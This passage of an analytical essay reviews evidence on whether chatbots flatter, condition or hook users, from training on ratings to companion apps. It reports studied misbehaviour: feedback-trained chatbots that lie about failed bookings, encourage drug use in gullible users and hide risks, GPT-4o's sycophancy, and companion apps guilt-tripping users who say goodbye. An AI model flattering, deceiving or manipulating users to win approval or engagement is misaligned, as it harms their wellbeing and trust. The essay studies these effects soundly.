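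The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posts at a steady rate regardless of likes. Gaps between posts were about 18%, or around eight hours, shorter when the average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% shorter for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. When the researchers sorted users into four groups, one group was largely insensitive to likes.

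Records like these can't rule out other causes. Someone who gets a puppy, for example, may post more photos and also get more likes because of the puppy. So the team also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The researchers set the number of likes each post appeared to get from other users. Posts got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varying between participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes (p = 0.013).

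This is probably the clearest demonstration that approval on a screen can change how often people do something. The effect was modest and took place over less than half an hour. The likes became less frequent but never stopped, so this wasn't a full test of extinction.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users spaced their posts. The best models combined learning from likes with habit. Men, older users and people who posted more often showed more signs of habit, while women and younger users adjusted more to their likes.

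In Turner and colleagues' model, "habit" means posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. This is a weaker sense of the word than in experiments where researchers make a reward worthless and see whether people carry on. A journalist who has to tweet every morning would look habitual by this measure, even though the reason is the job. Still, if the heaviest users respond least to reward, heavy use of a chatbot wouldn't be good evidence that its praise keeps people using it.

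Likes also come mostly from other users, who each have their own reasons for giving them. Experiments in which someone gives rewards to get a particular behaviour are more relevant to directed conditioning.

### Can software learn to steer choices with rewards?

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched an academic competition to test whether psychological rules of thumb or mathematical models are better at influencing people's choices. People repeatedly picked one of two options, and competitors arranged the rewards to make them pick a target option as often as possible. Both options had to carry the same number of rewards, so competitors couldn't just reward the target every time. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein later reported that the most effective schedule came from a mathematical model.

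*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used the same task but had software learn how to assign the rewards. A person saw two squares, clicked on one, and got a smiley face (a reward) or a sad face. One square was the secret target. The software had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game. Before each click, it decided whether each square would hold a reward, so an unclicked square could hold one that the person never saw.

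The researchers built the system in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate people, using the choices of 484 players who had faced no opponent. Given a player's past clicks and rewards, the network estimated how likely each square was to be the next choice. It also kept a running summary of the player's history.
2. They trained a second program, the opponent, against this imitation. Before each choice, the opponent received the summary and decided which squares would hold a reward. It scored whenever the imitation picked the target, and over many simulated games it learned to place rewards in ways that raised its score. Training it on real people would have taken far too long.
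3. They set the opponent on new people. The imitation no longer made any choices. It followed the real person's clicks and updated its summary, which the opponent used to place the next rewards.

The opponent's main strategy was to waste the rewards it had to put on the other square by placing them there when the person was about to click on the target. It placed the target's rewards when the person was likely to find them. In a made-up example, someone might find 18 of the 25 rewards on the target but only 4 of the 25 on the other square. Both squares had the same number of rewards, but the target would seem better to this person.

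The 157 people who played against the opponent chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The imitation had been somewhat easier to steer, choosing the target 76% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues also report success in two other tasks, one where people have to hold back a response and one where they exchange money. They trained one opponent in the money game to make the outcome fair, so the method doesn't have to be used against people's interests.

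This looks like directed conditioning, with the opponent as the optimising system. But comparing the result with 50% is weaker evidence than comparing it with a group of people who got the same 50 rewards in random places. The players also had no reason to care which square they clicked. Given what the opponent let them see, the target was the better choice, so they weren't acting against their own judgement.

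### How different is a conversation with a chatbot?

Dezfouli's opponent had several advantages that a chatbot doesn't normally have.

- **It controlled the reward.** Smiley faces were the only thing to be won in the game, and the opponent decided where each one went. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet mainly wants the spreadsheet to work. A company could withhold good answers to make them more rewarding when they come, but it would probably lose the customer.
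- **It had a fixed target.** The researchers chose the square before the game began, and could tell at once whether a person had clicked on it. There is no obvious equivalent in a conversation that moves from a recipe to a rash to a job application. "Use the chatbot more" would be a clear enough target, though, and a company can easily measure it.
- **It had many short trials.** Each click brought an immediate result and another chance to influence the player. A chatbot user may ask three questions on Monday and none until Thursday.

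The last difference may matter less than it seems, because Instagram users' posting followed their likes even though they typically left a day or more between posts. A company with months of conversations could also make up for slowness with quantity. The lack of control seems more serious, because a company can't easily hold back the rewarding part of a chatbot's reply without also holding back the useful part.

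The missing experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers could repeat Verplanck's study with a chatbot that agrees whenever the user offers an opinion. A second group would get as many agreeable remarks, at moments unrelated to their opinions. Later the chatbot would give both groups polite, neutral replies, which should be less likely than silence to make people leave. If agreement reinforces giving opinions, the first group should offer more of them while the chatbot agrees and fewer once it stops. Using a chatbot would also solve the problem that discredited the original study, since software can follow the procedure every time and keep a full record of what everyone said.

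## Are chatbots trained to keep users coming back?

Directed conditioning needs a person or system that aims at a behaviour, so it matters what companies train their chatbots to do. OpenAI, the best-documented case, trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings and monitors how often users return. In April 2025 it released a version that, according to employees, brought testers back more often. It withdrew that version within days because it flattered people. But OpenAI describes return visits as something it measures, not something it trains the model to increase.

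### From ratings to replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea. A model that has only learned to continue text might reply with encouragement, an insult or another question about cafés. Companies therefore train it to imitate good replies, and then train it further on ratings:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question. One points out that most people try to avoid soggy cereal, and the other calls the idea bold. A paid rater picks the better answer.
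2. People can't rate every answer, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices raters actually made.
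3. The chatbot answers many new questions and the reward model scores the answers. Software then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The score can combine several measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them. What the chatbot learns depends on how much weight each measure gets. If raters favour the flattering answer slightly too often, the chatbot will learn to flatter even though nobody asked it to.

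This process reinforces the chatbot, which is in the position of the rat, and the score is the food pellet. Whether the finished chatbot then reinforces anything in its users is a separate question that none of these steps measures.

### One reply or a long exchange

Call the user's message x and the chatbot's reply y. Training on single replies looks for the way of replying that makes the average score as high as possible:

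maximise E[ r(x, y) ]

E means the average over many messages and replies. Nothing that happens to the user after the reply appears in this formula.

Now suppose that training covers an exchange of H replies, and that the user can change along the way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent the user's beliefs, tastes and mood at step t by θ_t. In simplified notation, the objective becomes:

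maximise E[ r(θ₀, y₀) + r(θ₁, y₁) + … + r(θ_H₋₁, y_H₋₁) ]

Each reply can change the user, who then judges the next reply. The chatbot can therefore raise its total score by making the user easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues' example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees gets a score of −100, but it also makes him a believer, and he then gives each further conspiracy theory a score of 100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, the totals are:

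| Length of exchange | Leave Bob alone | Keep showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reply | 0 | −100 |
| 2 replies | 0 | 0 |
| 3 replies | 0 | 100 |
| 10 replies | 0 | 800 |

A system that looks only one reply ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that looks three or more replies ahead converts him, even though he didn't want to be converted at the start.

Short-sighted training isn't entirely safe, though. People rate a reply after reading it, so a chatbot can still get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding sure of itself or leaving out bad news. But it isn't rewarded for changing how they rate later replies. Some kinds of influence work only in the short run. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks but makes people trust the site less later, which is one reason YouTube explored taking longer-term effects into account. Training on longer exchanges therefore removes some incentives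 to influence people and adds others.

A company can also end up with something like the long objective without writing it down. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news recommender that learned only from its immediate results. It could improve its score by predicting clicks better or by making users more predictable. When the researchers added an outer loop that ran several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The loop favoured copies that had changed their users in ways that raised their scores, although no copy was trained on long-term results. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows what selection can do but doesn't measure how easily real people change.

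A company that tries several versions of a chatbot on its users and keeps the one they return to most is running a similar outer loop, though probably a much weaker one, because it has only a handful of versions to choose from.

### Training on simulated users

Paid raters usually judge conversations they had no part in. Companies can also train chatbots on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on such ratings could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

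The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations. They did this in four settings.

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
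- **Booking a trip.** The booking system failed, which the users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had worked, or to talk people out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
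- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting comes closest to the long-term objective, because the chatbot gained by changing what someone did before the next rating. However, Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

In real life, most people in therapy wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a few users who would. They gave these users backgrounds implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A system that maximises its score should be expected to do this, because it scores highest by giving each kind of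 user what they reward. The chatbot could use the backgrounds as clues to which users would reward harmful encouragement, whereas a paid rater who never talks to it provides no such clues.

Adding ordinary safety training as a safeguard did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which is harder to spot.

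The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Its conversations also lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The results are therefore better evidence that rewarding approval is risky than that chatbots will learn to change people over months. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which used real people and found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who rate them.

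Five months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a real product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't normally see, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. It later acknowledged more serious faults, including validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

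OpenAI explained that it had added a component to the score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main component, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with the rest. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had liked it, and has since called that decision "the wrong call".

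In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people soon tire of. But flattery can also keep users satisfied in the long term. If it makes them fonder of the chatbot, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could reward flattery more.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Users preferred the replies of the most successful version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The share of people returning each day or week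 had by then become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

This is close to directed conditioning, but the evidence has two gaps. The candidates also differed in how well they handled tasks such as science and coding, so testers may have come back for better answers rather than for the flattery. HH also won on preference, so it isn't clear that return visits were the reason it was chosen. OpenAI's teams later traced the flattery to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked, which suggests training for approval rather than for return visits.

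The withdrawal also counts in OpenAI's favour. The blogger varunprajan, in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, is very critical of such experiments but notes that a company interested only in engagement would have kept HH. This is a fair point, but it is weakened by the fact that HH was also embarrassing OpenAI in public. The earlier version that OpenAI went back to also had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and that version was one of them.

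Some people came back for GPT-4o's personality. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still used it every day. Many of those who protested its retirement found the newer model cold.

### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It said it also tracks how regularly people come back, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers at the company had suggested such reminders months earlier, but the idea lapsed. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small.

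OpenAI went further in January 2026, writing in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But conditioning depends more on how often someone does something than on how long they spend doing it. For example, a person who asks for reassurance forty times a day, for ten seconds each time, spends less than seven minutes a day doing so.

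Return visits also don't show that a chatbot is useful. Hailey, the anxious user described earlier, kept asking ChatGPT for predictions that made her more distressed, and each visit would have counted as a success. OpenAI could measure usefulness separately by asking people a few weeks later whether their visits had helped. It has said it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

Claims about the company's aims rest on evidence of very different strength:

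| Claim about OpenAI | Evidence | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| It monitors how often people return | Documented: OpenAI says so | Returning shows that ChatGPT is useful |
| It looked at return visits when comparing versions | Reported: four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI confirms that it looks at "usage patterns" | It should have listened more to its expert testers |
| It wanted 5% more daily users by the end of 2025 | Reported: an internal memo that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe | It aims for "healthy engagement" |
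| It trains the model to bring people back | Inferred from its commercial interests | It doesn't optimise for time spent |

The memo doesn't necessarily show an effort to keep users coming back, since a company can also get more daily users by attracting new people. But in an urgent message that came with it, the head of ChatGPT wrote that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. That suggests the company was discussing the style of the chatbot's replies as a way to grow.

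The inference in the last row plausibly describes what a company *could* do. Williams and colleagues cite Irvine and colleagues (2023) as a documented case of retraining a chatbot on its real users' conversations, and to support the point that optimising for engagement can increase use. This doesn't establish what OpenAI does, nor can we infer its competitors' practices from OpenAI's.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The document now centres on five values, the company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes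 a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

These are good aims, and a chatbot that met them would be poorly suited to conditioning anyone. However, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI released the flattering update anyway. A written rule only helps if developers enforce it through the training score and the checks before release.

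### How advertising changes the incentive

A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same each month however often they use it. Extra visits add to the company's computing costs and increase its revenue only if they make the subscriber more likely to renew. With advertising, each visit is another chance to earn revenue.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on its free tier and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. By the end of August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about $1 a year per weekly user. A Go subscription cost $96 a year in the US at its January price, so one new subscriber was worth roughly as much as the ads shown to a hundred average users. For now, OpenAI has more to gain from persuading a free user to subscribe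 than from a few more visits by that user. That could change, because the ads reached this level less than 200 days after launch.

What advertisers pay for also matters. At first they paid each time an ad appeared. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced payment per click, and by August most campaigns either used per-click payment or aimed at an outcome such as a sale. This system mainly rewards conversations in which someone is about to buy something. A long, intimate conversation about a breakup earns little, and OpenAI said at the outset that it would keep ads away from mental health and other sensitive topics. Still, a person in the habit of asking ChatGPT about everything will also ask it about hotels and running shoes, so the company has some reason to encourage that habit.

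Critics have mostly worried about a different danger, advertisers influencing the answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* asks how a traveller would know whether a chatbot recommended a hotel because it was the best choice or because the hotel had paid. The essay, from early 2026, notes that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Amazon's Rufus already carried ads. It bases its argument on the companies' incentives and what happened to Google's search results, and gives no example of a chatbot giving a paid-for answer.

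OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it labels them and keeps them separate. Even if this is true, OpenAI still has an incentive to bring people back, because an ad earns money only if someone is there to see it. OpenAI's terms also link ads to usage, since free-tier users who turn ads off get fewer messages a day.

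## Do users grow attached to chatbots or dependent on them?

A company that earns money from visits gains from a user's habit whether or not the user enjoys it, but the difference matters a lot to the user. Someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a day at work might feel only mild annoyance when it goes down, while someone who spends ten minutes each evening with a companion app might grieve when it shuts down permanently.

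Attachment is an emotional bond, such as feeling understood by a chatbot or sad without it. Dependence is more serious, and involves behavior such as failing to cut down despite trying, or continuing to use a chatbot despite the harm it does. Attachment is often harmless and needn't lead to dependence. In the best experiment on the question, friendlier chatbots made people somewhat more attached. The evidence of dependence is weaker, because it comes mainly from correlations and people's own accounts.

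### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure an experience gives (liking) from the drive to seek it again (wanting). The two usually go together, but not always. A gambler may get less and less pleasure from a fruit machine and still feel drawn to it. In severe cases, people pursue drugs or gambling even when doing so harms their health or livelihood. In milder and more common cases, such as heavy smartphone use, the activity crowds out sleep, exercise or company.

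In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot that acts like a friend can create such a gap. To do this, they needed to control precisely how friendly the chatbot was.

They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for a list of numbers, v, that would push these towards friendliness. They used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Software adjusted v until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. If h stands for the numbers at one of the model's middle layers, the steered model carries on from

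h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very friendly and at λ = −1 it is formal and distant. Told about a bad day at work, for example, the friendliest version might claim to have had days like that too, while the coldest might list ways of managing stress.

Steering the model was more complicated than telling it to be friendly in a system prompt, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner ("act more like a tool"), those that had only been prompted changed a great deal, while the steered model barely changed. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily friendlier as the steering got stronger, and that its replies still made sense.

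Steering the model to be friendlier also raised its score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than in the main trial. People who got a friendlier chatbot probably also got a more flattering one, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

### Four weeks with a friendly or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of five doses between −1 and 1. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of those who began the conversations, 91% reached the final session.

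In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and most of them answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot. The researchers recruited participants for both studies from the same pool but didn't randomly assign them to one study or the other, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of conversations are weaker than comparisons between doses.

The main results compare the two friendly versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

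| Measure | Friendly minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap didn't change significantly |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster with friendlier chatbots |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster with friendlier chatbots |
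| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The friendly chatbots lost most of their lead in engagingness, partly because people tired of them and partly because people warmed to the cold ones. Ratings of the friendly chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19. Over the nineteen sessions after the first, that comes to a loss of about 3 points and a gain of nearly 4. First impressions therefore overstate how much people will go on preferring friendliness, which matters for companies that train on ratings of single conversations.

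Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship rose with the chatbot's friendliness up to around λ = 0.5, then fell. Kirk and colleagues compare the fall to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. People may simply find it too much when a chatbot keeps describing its feelings.

Ordinary chatbots may be fairly close to the peak already. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, and scores had been rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The scores come from only one model, but they suggest that the more attractive doses in the trial weren't unusual.

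Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose about 1.2 points a week faster with the friendliest version than with the coldest. But most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether. The increase may therefore reflect the approaching end rather than a steadily growing bond.

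### Saying goodbye at the end of the trial

People's reported feelings may not match their behaviour, so Kirk and colleagues ended with a behavioural test. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and gave them the choice of saying goodbye to their chatbot or finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning participants more money.

After a month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than the rest (66 points against 36), which suggests that they weren't just being polite. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group did so. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who signed up for a month-long study.

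The effect of friendliness was less clear. Moderately friendly versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got quite a few, so the friendly and cold groups didn't differ significantly overall. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others, perhaps because they had hoped for a kinder farewell.

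### No benefit to health

Attachment to a chatbot would be less worrying if people grew attached because the chatbot was doing them good. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Friendly and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and their effects on social health didn't differ significantly. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly chatbot, but this boost shrank over the weeks.

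People who discussed their feelings with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone in the middle of the group past only about 2% of its members. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the politics group was a little better off and the feelings group was no different. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the feelings group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed.

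These results are strong evidence that friendliness itself didn't improve people's health over a month. They are weaker evidence on whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because everyone in the main trial used one. The chatbot also wasn't designed for therapy.

### Is this dependence, and is it conditioning?

The pattern resembles dependence because liking fell while wanting grew. People found the friendly chatbots less engaging over time and felt less understood by them, but were sadder to lose them. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a good friendship, where the novelty also wears off but mutual understanding grows.

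The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals. For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting, measured by separation distress, rose. The researchers sorted people by the direction of each trend, so a slight drift each way was enough, and many people with cold chatbots also fit the pattern. The 23% is therefore not the share of people the chatbot made dependent. The effect of friendliness is the difference between the groups, which was about one extra person in every 23. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed their feelings with a friendly chatbot and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

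Kirk and colleagues point out two ways in which their results differ from addiction. A higher dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse, but the highest level of friendliness put people off. People with severe dependence also keep using a drug despite harm, whereas the trial found no clear harm.

The trial has a more basic limitation as evidence of conditioning, because the researchers fixed how often people used the chatbot. Participants couldn't come back more often because the chatbot was nice, and payment gave them another reason to turn up. The chatbot's friendliness also didn't depend on anything in particular that they did. Finally, participants couldn't show extinction, since the experiment ended by taking the chatbot away.

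The closest measure of whether people would return was their intention to seek AI companionship, which ended up about 6 points out of 100 higher with the friendly chatbots than with the cold ones. A single friendly conversation had no such effect a month later. But people don't always do what they intend. Guingrich and Graziano found that after a three-week trial, fewer people had kept using Replika than had kept playing word games.

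A cheap extension would make the trial much more informative about conditioning. Researchers could keep the chatbot available after the last payment and count who came back. If friendliness reinforces use, people with the friendlier versions should return more often at first, then less often after the researchers remove the added friendliness from every version without telling participants.

### Are heavy users worse off?

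*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

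None of the assigned differences had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But regardless of group, people who chose to use ChatGPT more than they had to did consistently worse.

Only the first of these two findings comes from randomisation, so together they don't show that heavy use makes people lonely. People decided for themselves how much extra time to spend, and someone going through a lonely month may well spend more. Hailey, the anxious user described earlier, used ChatGPT most during a breakup, which ChatGPT probably didn't cause. Heavy use could also make people lonelier by taking up their evenings, and the correlation would look the same in either case.

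*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives a different impression of the same trial. It reports that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the voice may affect how long people talk. Suppose an engaging voice keeps cheerful people chatting for an hour, while only the loneliest people type for that long. Comparing everyone who spent an hour would then make the voice seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect on it. The revised paper's finding of no significant effects is safer to rely on.

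Phang and colleagues also report that, on average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year or anything else that changed that month could explain both changes.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited (39%) finished the trial. If people who disliked their version of ChatGPT were more likely to leave, those who stayed may not be typical. The null result also doesn't prove that a chatbot's style makes no difference to attachment. Each of the nine groups had only about 109 people, and the researchers changed the voice's personality with a system prompt. The Oxford and AI Security Institute trial had about 800 people on each side of its main comparison and changed the model's style more forcefully. Its effects on attachment were still modest, and a smaller trial could easily have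 missed them.

The engaging voice expressed more warmth than the neutral voice, according to Phang and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have reliably drawn more emotion from users.

### How common is emotional use of ChatGPT?

A trial whose participants are asked to use a chatbot for five minutes a day may include few people at risk of dependence, so Phang and colleagues also examined more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A language model, rather than a person, read the conversations and answered set questions about each one, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

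The study focused on the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, meaning anyone who was among the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 of these people, most showed a given emotional sign rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

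The team also followed heavy users over time. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell, but for a small number it clearly rose. This is more direct evidence, and it counts against the idea that heavy use usually leads to emotional reliance. But people entered the group on a day when they used ChatGPT unusually heavily, so some decline might have happened anyway. The researchers also couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the increases.

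In a survey with 4,076 responses, a minority of both heavy and ordinary voice users considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to say so, and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey could have missed some of the people who relied on voice mode most, because answering was optional and the survey appeared on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones.

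An emotional conversation isn't in itself a sign of dependence. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bereavement for a week and then stops would score highly on several of these measures. Averages can also hide a problem that affects few people. If 1% of users became badly dependent, the typical user's record would look the same as it does now.

### Chatbots that won't let people leave

Many users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives the apps a chance to keep them from going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

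To see how apps respond, the researchers tested six of them, with 200 conversations each. They call these "real farewells", but the users weren't real. GPT-4o wrote four messages as a user might, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
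- saying or implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- describing the chatbot as physically holding the user back.

Five apps used at least one of these in an average of 37% of farewells, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and got either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

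| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Likelihood of quitting the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye, but the starting point was close to zero. The most effective reply gained about three messages and 80 seconds.

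Much of the extra conversation was people trying to leave. Among those who replied to a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they were going and 43% were polite about it. One person answered a plea to stay by telling the chatbot to take care of itself. Others were annoyed, and some of the extra messages were complaints. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained why they stayed after the "one more thing" reply.

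This is good evidence of manipulation in the sense used here, because the replies use guilt, politeness or curiosity without giving people a reason to stay. It isn't evidence of attachment, because the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and very few people form a bond with Jessie in five minutes.

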